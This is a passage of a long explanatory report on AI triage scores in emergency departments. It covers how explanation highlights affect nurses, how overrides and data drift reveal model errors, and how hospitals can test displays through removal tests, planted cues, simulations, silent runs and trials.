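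With written explanations, the share of the physicians who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first than when they answered before seeing it. This is another reason to ask the nurse for an acuity level before showing the model's.

News coverage of the study emphasized that physicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a written explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Written explanations helped physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely than it did without AI. The study therefore supports caution about showing fluent text to inexperienced users, but it is much weaker evidence that explanations harm clinicians.

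An experienced triage nurse may be better placed than these physicians, because she is used to assigning acuity levels and can examine the patient. A nurse new to triage may be more like the medical students.

### Faithful or plausible

A plausible highlight looks like a good clinical reason, whether or not it is faithful to what the model used. Designers want every highlight to be both, but a model can predict well from patterns that look absurd to a nurse. Showing those patterns may lead the nurse to dismiss a correct score, but filtering them out hides a sign that the model may have gone wrong.

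The argument for showing odd highlights is that they can warn nurses that a score is wrong. In the X-ray experiment, explanations of wrong advice were generally much less correct than explanations of right advice. When participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they found less correct color maps more useful. Filtering out odd highlights would remove these clues and leave wrong scores with plausible explanations, a combination that persuaded people in the same experiment.

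The argument for plausible highlights is that a reason has to make sense to nurses to be useful. If they reject good recommendations because the model relied on a pattern they don't recognize, sick patients wait longer.

Some evidence suggests that familiar explanations can help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with an AI's prediction alone and 82.7% accurate when they also saw an explanation designed to resemble their own reasoning. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found clear increases in trust and confidence, but the increase in accuracy could have been due to chance. These results support explaining a model in familiar terms, but they don't show that it is safe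 to hide the odd reasons behind its output.

How much an odd highlight should count against a score depends on how often the model is right. In an invented example, a tool disagrees with nurses 100 times, and odd highlights appear on 10% of its right recommendations and 30% of its wrong ones. If the tool is right 60 times, 6 right recommendations and 12 wrong ones will have odd highlights, so rejecting them all prevents more mistakes than it causes. If it is right 90 times, 9 right recommendations and 3 wrong ones will have odd highlights, and rejecting them all causes more mistakes than it prevents. Ignoring the score whenever the highlights look odd is therefore a poor general rule.

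### One odd reason, two patients

Nurses at the Mayo departments may have tended to record a respiratory rate of 18 for people who looked well. A hypothetical model that learned this pattern might add 3 points of risk for a rate of 16 and subtract 4 for a rate of 18. It recommends level 2 when the risk reaches 10%.

Two breathless patients arrive, and the nurse puts both at level 3. The man has a clot in his lungs and should be at level 2, while the woman has a chest cold and level 3 is right. In this invented model, the effects simply add up.

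| | Man, 70 | Woman, 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk (%) | 4 | 4 |
| Breathlessness | +4 | +4 |
| Oxygen saturation | +3 (93%) | 0 (98%) |
| Age | +2 | 0 |
| Respiratory rate 16 | +3 | +3 |
| **Final risk (%)** | **16** | **11** |
| Risk without the respiratory rate's effect (%) | 13 | 8 |

A faithful screen shows a recommendation of level 2 for both patients and lists "respiratory rate 16" among the reasons. Since 16 is normal, the nurse may decide that the model's reasoning makes no sense and keep both at level 3, which is right for the woman but dangerous for the man.

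A filtered screen leaves out the respiratory rate. The man's list becomes "breathlessness, oxygen saturation 93%, age 70", and the nurse might well move him to level 2 on that basis. The woman's list is only "breathlessness". If the nurse accepts that recommendation too, the woman takes a place that someone sicker may need, and the screen doesn't show that a charting habit pushed her score over the threshold.

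The nurse needs to know whether the odd reason decided the level, and neither list shows her that. The screen could keep the faithful list and add "still level 2 without the respiratory rate" for the man and "level 3 without the respiratory rate" for the woman. To work this out with a more complex model, the software would have to recalculate the score using a typical respiratory rate.

This would not solve everything, because a bad pattern that an odd highlight exposes in one patient can go unnoticed in the next. Suppose the nurse had guessed the man's respiratory rate and entered 18. The model would have estimated his risk at 9%, consistent with level 3, and the screen would have listed "respiratory rate 18" as a reason for the lower score. That reason looks sensible, but it comes from the same charting habit.

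It is therefore better to correct the model than to edit the list of highlighted findings. Developers can constrain many models so that a faster respiratory rate never lowers the predicted risk, with a separate input for dangerously slow breathing. This may reduce accuracy somewhat, because the charting habit is some evidence of how ill a patient looked. But that evidence comes from the nurse's own first impression, which a second check should not repeat.

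## How a nurse or a department can tell that the model has erred

A nurse can catch some wrong scores at the desk by checking the highlighted findings against the patient. Other errors look sensible in each case, and a department can find them only by comparing thousands of scores with what its nurses did and how the patients fared. Both kinds of checking fail if nurses stop looking at the findings or are afraid to disagree with the score.

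### Four checks at the desk

The quickest check is whether the highlighted value is correct. An oximeter can misread on cold fingers, as in the earlier example, and a nurse who sees "respiratory rate 42" may remember counting 24. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*, interviewed 22 nurses in Shanghai, one of whom measures again by hand when the monitoring system flags an abnormal reading. Such checks catch only the errors in values shown on the screen. A pulse of 170 typed as 70 looks normal, lowers the score, and may not appear in a list of reasons for concern.

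An accurate value may still have little bearing on urgency. A two-year-old with a small cut on the chin may have a pulse of 160 because she is screaming. Asking whether a finding bears on urgency lets the nurse set aside irrelevant highlights and true findings with a harmless cause. It won't reveal when the model gives a relevant finding too much weight, as it did with the 34-year-old's heart rate of 102. It can also lead the nurse to dismiss a finding that matters. She might decide "that's just her lungs" and leave the woman with the cat bite at level 3.

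The nurse can then ask what information the model never received. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the health policy researcher Ziad Obermeyer gives the examples of how patients walk and how they answer questions. Melissa Beebe, a nurse in the same article, describes a chest sensor that UC Davis Health tried on a transplant ward, partly to detect strokes caused by bleeding. It measured heart rate, temperature and breathing, which Beebe says change late in such a stroke. It did not measure earlier signs, such as slurred speech or being hard to wake. Nurses can make this check only if they know roughly what the model's inputs are, so a short list of them belongs in training. The check doesn't help with facts that nobody at the desk knows, such as the insulin listed in an old record.

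If one finding still looks doubtful, the nurse needs to know whether the level would stand without it. The woman with the cat bite would still have two reasons for level 2 without her oxygen reading. If removing a reading would change the recommendation to level 3, it is worth measuring again. Only recalculating the score can show whether the level would change. Even if it stays the same, it isn't necessarily right, because the model may also be wrong about another finding that carries the same information.

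These checks work poorly against a low score based on too little information. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* warns that sepsis models could predict low risk simply because staff have done few tests, and that the false reassurance might then delay further tests. At triage, a confused man with only a pulse and a temperature on record could get level 3, with both readings accurately highlighted as normal. The missing measurements are the sign that his score may be wrong.

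### The dialysis catheter

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, caught a problem that a list of highlights could easily have left out. Scientific American reports that he was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

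When Hart examined the patient, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart's objection came from looking at the patient. Studying the alert would probably not have helped, since the low blood pressure was real and a good reason to suspect sepsis. The alert may have been correct. The mistake was going straight from "possible sepsis" to the standard treatment, and a nurse who asked only whether the score was right could have missed that.

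This account comes from Hart, and the hospital would not comment, so it is hard to know what the fluids would have done. The case also ended well partly because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

### How much an odd highlight tells

Suppose that 10% of all a tool's scores are wrong, and that highlights look odd in 40% of wrong cases and 15% of right ones. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 scores:

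| | Score wrong | Score right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights look odd | 40 | 135 | 175 |
| Highlights look normal | 60 | 765 | 825 |
| **Total** | **100** | **900** | **1,000** |

The chance that a score with an odd highlight is wrong is 40 out of 175, or 23%:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{odd}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.15} \approx 0.23$$

A normal-looking list lowers the chance of error only from 10% to 7% (60 out of 825).

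An odd highlight is therefore a reason to look at the patient again, but a poor reason to reject the score, which is still right more than three times out of four. If nurses rechecked every patient with odd highlights, about one in four of those patients would have a wrong score, compared with one in ten if they chose patients at random. They would still miss 60 of the 100 errors.

As the earlier example of 100 disagreements showed, an odd highlight is more likely to mean the score is wrong when the tool is often wrong. A department could estimate its own figures by adding a "these reasons look odd" button and later comparing the marked cases with their outcomes.

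### Errors that one nurse cannot see

Suppose a tool is wrong for 10% of most patients but 20% of those who speak through an interpreter, and that one arrival in 20 needs an interpreter. A nurse who triages 600 people in a month would see about 30 such patients, and the tool would be wrong for about six of them, compared with three at the 10% rate. Even at that lower rate, chance would produce six or more errors about 7% of the time. The nurse would also have to learn what happened to all 30 patients. With the same invented rates, a department with 60,000 visits a year would have about 600 errors in this group instead of 300, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

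Some systematic errors can also look like good judgment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) describes a sepsis model made by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That fell to 63% when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture. Mirugwe concludes that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion instead of physiology. Epic says its second version performs better, according to Scientific American.

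This fault would be hard to notice at the bedside, because an alert that agrees with what the team already suspects would seem like a good one. An analysis of what the model could do before the suspicion arose revealed it. The equivalent check for a triage tool is to measure its accuracy using only information from before the nurse chose a level.

### What an override log can show

Six emergency departments in Taiwan required nurses to record a reason whenever they changed the triage level proposed by their software, which applied fixed rules and did not use AI. *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) covers 45,364 injured children who came to these departments between 2015 and 2019. Nurses changed 1,144 of the proposed levels, or 2.5%.

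| Reason for the change | Children |
|---|---|
| Abnormal pulse, breathing or oxygen reading, but the child looked well and had a minor injury | 1,083 |
| Normal vital signs, but the child looked ill | 34 |
| Normal vital signs and appearance, but nobody could console the child | 15 |
| Other | 12 |

Nurses moved 1,095 of these children to a less urgent level, most of them from level 2, and 49 to a more urgent one. They attributed the abnormal readings to distress in 447 cases and to severe pain in 80.

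The changes seem to have been mostly sound. Of all the children the software placed at level 2, 10.7% needed a hospital bed or died in the department, compared with 2.6% of those whose level a nurse changed. The final levels also predicted admission slightly better than the software's did.

The pattern of overrides is more useful than any single one. Nearly 93% of the changes involved children under six, and Liu and colleagues suggest giving vital signs less weight in younger children. A nurse working alone would know that toddlers cry at triage, but not that the overrides were concentrated in this age group.

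A department can also use the log to look for nurses' own mistakes. Of the children whose levels nurses changed, nine went to intensive care and one died, but the published totals don't show whether nurses had moved them up or down. A department with a similar log should start with the records of children who died or went to intensive care after a nurse changed their level.

Override rates are hard to interpret by themselves, because a low rate can mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking it. Nurses changed 1.5% of levels at the academic centers and 4.1% at the district hospitals, perhaps because the two groups of nurses differed in experience with badly injured children. The rate also depends on the reviewer's role. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* covers 15,196 calls in which emergency physicians advised nurses on a phone line that uses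 triage software. The physicians agreed with the software in 56% of calls, chose less urgent care in 34% and chose more urgent care in 10%. Nurses may have consulted them mainly about doubtful calls, but a physician whose task is to review the advice also has more reason to disagree than a triage nurse with patients waiting.

Someone has to read the records to tell whether a nurse was right to override a score. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a study of medication alerts in an emergency department, randomly sampled records from different groups. Reviewers judged whether each alert was appropriate and, separately, whether the physician's response was. Judging acuity scores and nurses' overrides the same way would show which overrides corrected an error and which introduced one.

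A triage review should also sample visits on which the nurse and the model agreed, because errors they share don't appear in the override log. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 visits, and reviewers read all 100 plus 50 of the other 900. If two of those 50 visits have the wrong acuity level, the best estimate is 36 shared errors among the 900. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 120, but reviewing only the overrides would find none of these errors.

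### When the patients or the paperwork change

A model that works well at first may also start to make errors later. *Validation is not enough* distinguishes changes in the patients from changes in workflow, such as missing or late data. These changes need different responses. A flu season may require no fix, but a new triage form that enters a respiratory rate of 16 by default needs fixing at once.

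Highlights can help a department notice when patients' records have changed since the model was trained. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, trained an admission model on earlier visits to Southampton General Hospital and ran it on records from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They calculated each finding's share of the total attribution for each patient, then averaged those shares by week. Around March 2020, respiratory rate and means of arrival began to account for more of the predictions, and the patient's main complaint for less.

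The model's ranking score did not measurably fall in those first weeks. Over the whole pandemic period, though, it was 0.826, down from 0.856, and the model raised more false alarms.

Part of the change was in how staff recorded complaints. The hospital's system had no complaint category for COVID-19 at first, so staff used vague ones such as "unwell adult". After the hospital added the category, a model trained earlier could only treat it as missing information.

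A shift in the highlights doesn't prove that the model is wrong. Respiratory rate had also gained importance in December 2019, possibly because of flu. The model can also get worse without any change in the highlights if the same findings begin to lead to different outcomes.

More recent work shows that a model's ranking score can stay high for years while its risk estimates become less accurate. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on visits to a Western Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 455,496 visits from the next six years. Its average ranking score was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in training. But the typical gap between predicted and actual risk grew from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, and its bed forecast, almost exact in training, was wrong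 by an average of about seven beds a day.

This matters for triage because acuity levels depend on thresholds. Suppose a tool recommends level 2 at a predicted risk of 10%, and its predictions fall to two-thirds of the true risk. A patient with a true risk of 12% would get a prediction of 8% and stay at level 3, even though the tool would still rank every patient correctly. In the Australian data, retraining the model every six months reduced the average error to about four beds, and retraining every three months did no better.

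Both studies used old records, so they show that monitoring could have detected a change, but not that it would have made patients safer.

Nurses sometimes notice a change before anyone has analyzed the data. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts after nurses reported getting too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that daily alerts rose 43% between the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases, while the number of inpatients fell 35%. They didn't measure how many alerts were correct, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Still, the nurses were right about the volume. They would have had much more trouble noticing if alerts had stopped appearing for some patients, because they would have seen nothing to report.

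Breaking results down by patient group can reveal failures that the overall figure hides. Mirugwe gives the example of a tool that is 92% accurate overall but 74% accurate in one group. If that group makes up a tenth of patients, the tool is 94% accurate for everyone else, so the group's poor results lower the overall figure by only two points. At triage, the breakdown should cover at least age, race, language and main complaint, and include undertriage as well as overall accuracy.

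A department also needs to decide in advance what it will do about a bad result. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists recalibrating, retraining, restricting or withdrawing the system, depending on the risk. Restricting it could mean turning off recommendations for one group of patients while the vendor investigates. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that regulators encourage monitoring without specifying how to detect a decline in performance, and that many health systems lack the staff and equipment to monitor routinely.

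### Staying alert when errors are rare

A better model can make its remaining errors harder to catch. AHRQ warns that clinicians who seldom see a model fail may become less vigilant and miss its few errors. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, the safety researcher Raj Ratwani describes an experiment in which 75% of physicians missed an error in AI-written messages. Finding a mistake in a message is different from judging a patient at the desk, but both depend on someone staying suspicious of text that is usually fine.

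A more accurate model can leave fewer errors uncaught even if people catch a smaller share of them. Tajima cites an experiment in which people agreed with an AI about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate, and 82% of the time when told it was 95% accurate. If those stated accuracies were correct and people agreed equally often with right and wrong answers, then of every 100 answers they would accept about 30 wrong ones from the weaker AI and 4 from the stronger one. The participants were members of the public predicting the results of speed dates, so these rates are not a basis for planning a triage desk.

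False alarms also make clinicians pay less attention to alerts. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* mentions an earlier rule-based alert for triage nurses that produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. In 2023, staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's sepsis alerts, according to Mirugwe. When staff acknowledge so few alerts, a department can learn little about the alerts from an override log, because staff never seriously considered most of them.

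Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024) that human vigilance is unreliable, and they suggest designing systems to support it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Price proposes giving clinicians clear, limited oversight roles, along with training and continued monitoring. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as something that must work without constant supervision.

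A limited role for the triage nurse could mean confirming doubtful readings and adding information the model lacks, while the department is responsible for the model's weights and thresholds. Mao and colleagues note that Chinese triage nurses have three to five minutes to gather the information and assign a level, which leaves no time to audit an algorithm.

The nurses Chen and colleagues interviewed wanted to get better at judging AI output and handling equipment failures. One described a case in which the AI triage system gave inaccurate information for a patient with several illnesses, so the nurse assigned the triage level independently. Cases like that from the department's own log would make good training material if mixed with cases in which the tool was right and the nurse was wrong. Otherwise, nurses may simply learn to distrust the tool.

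*NAIL-G* (Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader curriculum that includes verifying AI output, raising concerns and learning from incidents. It is a conceptual framework, so there is no evidence yet that nurses who follow it catch more errors.

### What overriding costs the nurse

Disagreeing with software usually takes more work than accepting its advice. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid lump is harmless after an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer. To override the tool, the doctor has to document and justify the decision and reassure the patient, and may be liable if the tool is right. A triage nurse who keeps level 3 against a recommendation of level 2 is in much the same position, because if the patient deteriorates, the record will show that the nurse dismissed a warning.

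Nurses may also have less authority than the doctor in that example. One of the Shanghai nurses told Chen and colleagues that the triage system made the work feel more like a doctor's, but added, "I do not have the authority of a doctor." In Nevada, Hart's refusal looked like defiance until a doctor agreed with him. Beebe told Scientific American that when she and other nurses questioned the chest sensor, they felt others saw them as resistant to technology. UC Davis Health later decided not to adopt the sensor because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

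Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals state when nurses should accept, question or override a recommendation, and consider protecting those who follow the rules in good faith when the AI proves wrong. Their survey didn't test either measure. To be useful at triage, the protection would also have to cover reasonable overrides. Otherwise, nurses would have one more reason to go along with a score they doubted.

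A log that requires a typed explanation only for overrides can add to the pressure on a busy nurse to agree with the score. A few one-tap choices, such as "reading was wrong", "patient looks worse" or "known long-term condition", would reduce that pressure because they take seconds, and the department could still count the reasons for overrides. Managers should use the entries to find faults in the tool and keep them out of nurses' performance reviews. A nurse who thinks an alert is about to cause harm also needs a named doctor to call straight away.

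## Testing a display before and after it reaches patients

A hospital can test a triage display in stages: in the lab without clinicians, in a simulation with triage nurses, on real patients with its output hidden from staff, and finally in a randomized trial. The early tests cost little and can rule out a bad display, but only the trial can show whether highlights help patients more than the score alone does. The failure rules below are suggestions, but a department should write down whichever rules it chooses before it sees any results.

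| Test | What the testers do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Remove or change highlighted findings and rerun the model | The score moves no more than when they remove other findings, or a trivial change reshuffles the list |
| Planted cue | Train a copy of the model to rely on a meaningless field | The display omits the field, or lists it for a model that ignores it |
| Simulation | Give nurses right and wrong scores, with and without highlights | Highlights lead nurses to undertriage more patients when the score is wrong |
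| Silent run | Run the tool on real arrivals and hide the output | The model does much worse than on old records, or readings arrive late or blank |
| Randomized trial | Compare the score alone with the score plus highlights | Highlights do not raise the share of critically ill patients at level 1 or 2, or they cause more undertriage elsewhere |

### Removing a highlighted finding

If a highlighted finding drove the score, removing it should change the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two ways to measure this. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when a tester removes the top findings. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the tester keeps only those findings. A faithful list should have a high comprehensiveness value and a low sufficiency value.

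The earlier hypothetical model shows why a hospital should ask for both. It predicted a 30% risk from heart rate, oxygen saturation and age, and its Shapley values ranked oxygen saturation and heart rate highest.

| Pair of findings | Fall in risk when the tester removes the pair (points) | Fall when the tester keeps only the pair (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen and heart rate | 24 | 8 |
| Oxygen and age | 22 | 16 |
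| Heart rate and age | 20 | 18 |

A vendor could truthfully report that removing the two highlighted findings cut the risk from 30% to 6%, but removing either of the other pairs lowers it nearly as much. Keeping only the highlighted pair separates the good list from the others much better. The result of either test means little without a comparison. *TabSHAP* (2026) compares three orders for deleting findings from heart-disease records: its own ranking, a SHAP ranking from an XGBoost model, and random order.

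The fall in the score when a finding is removed doesn't have to equal that finding's Shapley value, as the oxygen reading in this model showed earlier. Testers should remove related findings, such as pulse and blood pressure, both individually and together.

Vendors may report that Shapley values add up to the full change in the score. Shapley values do this by design, so the check shows only that the arithmetic works.

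Some tests reduce the comparison to a single number. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a faithfulness estimate that runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the attributions fully match how the model responds to changed inputs. A hospital should ask for the estimate among patients near the line between levels 2 and 3, the group that matters most, because an average across all patients could hide poor results there.

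Removing a finding can also mislead, because a record with a missing or impossible pulse value may be unlike anything in the training data. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes the objection that the score may then change because the record is strange, even if the finding was unimportant. One remedy is to remove the finding from all the records and retrain the model, but a retrained model can switch to related inputs. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) gives this as the reason five explanation methods got almost the same results on income and credit data. Retraining also produces a different model from the one used at the triage desk. For a triage tool, it seems better to keep the model and replace the finding with several plausible values, such as respiratory rates from similar patients.

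### Small changes and a second method

Testers can also alter a finding slightly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out a measure that adds random noise to the top-ranked findings and averages how far the prediction moves:

$$\text{prediction gap} = \text{average of } |s(x) - s(x')|$$

Here *s*(*x*) is the score for the patient's real record and *s*(*x*′) is the score after the noise is added. At triage, the noise should resemble ordinary measurement error, such as one or two breaths a minute. Models built from decision trees change their predictions only when a value crosses a cutoff, so 23 and 24 breaths a minute may give the same score even if breathing rate matters a great deal. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that a highlight is bad, and testers need to try larger changes too.

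The list of findings should stay much the same when a patient's measurements change slightly. If a recount changes the respiratory rate from 24 to 23 and the screen replaces "respiratory rate" with "age", the nurse was reading an artifact of the software. Running a second attribution method on the same baseline can also reveal fragile lists. If the two methods rank different findings first, the removal test can show whether one describes the model better. If both findings pass, they probably carry the same information, and the screen should show them together.

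Testers can check the reasons a language model gives by changing each cited finding and asking again, much as the earlier experiment on medical exam questions did. They also have to submit the unaltered record more than once to learn how often the acuity level changes when the findings stay the same.

### Planting a false cue

A display can pass all of these tests and still fail to alert anyone to a bad habit in the model. Testers can check for this by deliberately giving a model a bad habit.

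Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with medical images. They pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age. Next, they added the tag to X-rays that the model had put in other age groups, and counted the model as relying on the tag if it moved more than 85% of them to the pre-puberty group. For a clean model, the figure had to be below 10%.

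When an X-ray contained the tag, the explanations for the tag-reliant model usually pointed to it. But explanations for the clean model, which didn't use the tag, also tended to point to it. On X-rays without the tag, the explanations gave little sign that anything was wrong with the tag-reliant model. They also did much worse with a blurred background, a subtler cue than the tag.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. They did not warn half of the groups that the model might rely on a false cue. In those groups, the median rating for a model that did rely on one was 3 out of 5 with each of three kinds of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only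 those who saw explanations that test for named concepts, such as "tag", clearly rejected it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, contrary to Adebayo and colleagues, that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. Adebayo and colleagues also tested only image models, so their results don't show how SHAP would do on a triage record, which a developer can test directly.

The developer could test the display by adding a meaningless field, such as the triage booth number, to a copy of the training records and entering "booth 3" for most patients at level 2. After training a second model on this copy, the developer would switch other patients to booth 3 and count how many move to level 2. If most do, the display should list "booth 3" among the reasons for the second model's scores but not the original model's. A display that filters out odd highlights would fail this test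 because it would hide "booth 3" even when the second model relies on it.

A planted cue is harder for nurses to spot when it looks clinical. If the developer plants the pattern in a respiratory rate of exactly 16, a faithful screen will list "respiratory rate 16", and nurses may see nothing wrong with it. Showing nurses such screens without warning would reveal whether the department can rely on them to notice. A hospital usually can't retrain a vendor's model, but it can ask the vendor for the results of this test before buying.

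### A simulation with triage nurses

The simulation needs four arms: no AI, the score only, highlights only, and both. Morey's experiment had this structure and found that annotations had little effect once a prediction was on the screen, but nearly all its participants were students. Ohio State University reports that the researchers want such tests to cover good, mediocre and poor AI performance. A triage version would use working triage nurses and include obvious mistakes, plausible mistakes and correct scores.

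In every arm, the nurse should enter an acuity level, look at the screen, and enter a final level. Nurses in the arm without AI also need a chance to review their first answer. Otherwise, the other arms might do better only because their nurses reconsidered.

The testers should write the scores and highlights themselves, as Mastrianni and colleagues did, so that they control which ones are wrong. They can also show the same patient with different highlights. Suppose the simulated tool wrongly recommends level 3 for the 28-year-old with a possible ectopic pregnancy. Half the nurses who see highlights would get "age 28, temperature 36.7°C", and the other half would get "heart rate 120, blood pressure 92/50". Any difference between the two groups would come from the highlights or from chance, since the patient and the score are the same. Repeating this for patients with right and wrong scores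 covers all four combinations of score and highlights.

The testers should also shuffle the cases, so that practice can't explain differences between displays, as it might have in the CORONET study by Wysocki and colleagues. The testers also need many more wrong scores than that study's two in ten.

Written cases also make triage too easy. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* points out that they give the reader preselected facts, whereas a nurse at the desk has to gather them. An actor playing the patient, or software that reveals a fact only when the nurse asks for it, would test whether a reassuring display makes nurses ask fewer questions. The case should also include a sign the model never receives, such as a gray face.

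### What to measure

Undertriage is the most important measure because it leaves sick patients waiting. Testers should also count correct changes, where the nurse's first level was wrong and the final one is right, and harmful changes, where the reverse happens. Reporting only the total number of changes would mix the two.

Testers should report weight of advice separately for right and wrong advice. The measure is also crude on a five-level scale, because if the nurse chose level 3 and the model recommends level 2, the weight can usually only be 0 or 1. Asking the nurse to estimate the patient's risk as a percentage before and after seeing the display gives a finer measure. Testers should also record how long the nurse takes after the screen appears and whether the nurse uses that time to repeat a measurement.

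Trust and satisfaction ratings can't replace these measures. In the Vienna experiment, physicians remembered trusting a system more when its reasons were random numbers. Mastrianni and colleagues cite research in which explanations raised clinicians' confidence in a system even when they thought the explanations were poor. They also report that people find a system less useful when it makes them answer before showing its advice. A hospital that chose by ratings might therefore reject having nurses answer first, which is the safer order for a second check.

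Asking clinicians what they want has the same problem. Before the CORONET test, 20 of the 23 participants said they wanted to know which findings contributed to a recommendation, yet most understood the tool's errors no better after seeing those findings. Ratings are still worth collecting because nurses may stop reading a display they dislike, but ratings don't measure whether the display helps nurses understand the AI's errors.

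### When the average improves and the harm grows

The invented results below are for 1,000 decisions in each arm. The score is right in 800 and wrong in 200.

| Arm | Correct levels when the score is right | Correct levels when the score is wrong | Overall accuracy | Errors when the score is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 560 of 800 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 70.0% | 60 |
| Highlights only | 592 of 800 (74%) | 132 of 200 (66%) | 72.4% | 68 |
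| Score only | 640 of 800 (80%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 74.0% | 100 |
| Score and highlights | 688 of 800 (86%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 76.8% | 120 |

Nurses are most accurate overall with the full display. But on cases where the AI score is wrong, they make 20 more errors with the full display than with the score alone, and twice as many as with no AI. If the extra errors involve patients like the 28-year-old, and most of the gains come from avoiding needless level 2s, the full display is probably the more dangerous display.

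The average also depends on how many wrong scores the testers included. If 40% of the scores had been wrong and nurses had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been 68.0% with the score alone and 67.6% with highlights added, reversing the result. Testers should therefore report results separately for cases with right and wrong scores, then estimate the overall effect from the tool's actual error rate in that department.

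### Running the tool silently

In a silent run, the software scores real patients as they arrive, but clinicians don't see the output. This can expose faults that tests on old records miss. *The silent trial*, published in 2022, reports on a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its score for ranking patients fell from 0.90 out of 1 on the original data to 0.50 on live patients, no better than chance. The patients' ages, the side of the blockage and the image format had all shifted. After the team corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

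A silent run also shows whether the software gets its data in time. *DEPLOYR*, a Stanford framework for running models inside medical records, adds that a silent run can reveal whether developers chose their test patients using information nobody had at the time. For example, a triage model might look good on old records partly because the developers left out patients who walked out before seeing a doctor, even though a triage nurse can't know who will walk out.

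To test a display, the department should save the highlights along with the scores. Reviewers can then check how often a listed value was a default or a typing error, and how many alerts each shift would have produced. They can also mark which lists look odd and check whether those scores were wrong more often than the others. This comparison would provide measured percentages to replace the invented ones in the earlier calculation of what an odd highlight means.

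The run has to be long enough to estimate how often the model flags critically ill patients. A department with 160 arrivals a day, 3% of them critically ill, would see about 144 such patients in a month. If the model flagged 80% of them, its true rate could plausibly be from 73 to 86%. Measuring the rate for smaller groups, such as critically ill patients who need an interpreter, would take much longer.

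Most published silent runs don't go this far. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies, which overwhelmingly reported technical measures of accuracy. Far fewer checked the output against what was happening to patients, and there was less discussion of how people would use the tool. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says no formal guidelines exist for these trials, and that a project called CANAIRI is developing guidance.

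A silent run cannot show how nurses will respond to the display, because they don't see it. Once the display goes live, simple accuracy figures become harder to interpret. If a nurse acts on a warning and early treatment keeps the patient out of intensive care, the correct warning can look like a false alarm. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* concludes that evaluating a tool after it goes live generally requires methods for estimating cause and effect.

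### A trial of the highlights themselves

The most useful trial would randomly assign nurses to see either the score alone or the score plus highlights. A department that already uses a tool like TriageGO could do this by hiding the explanatory sentence from half its nurses, if the maker agreed.

The number of patients depends on the difference the trial has to detect. Using the usual 5% limit on false positives and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of critically ill patients in each arm is:

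$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

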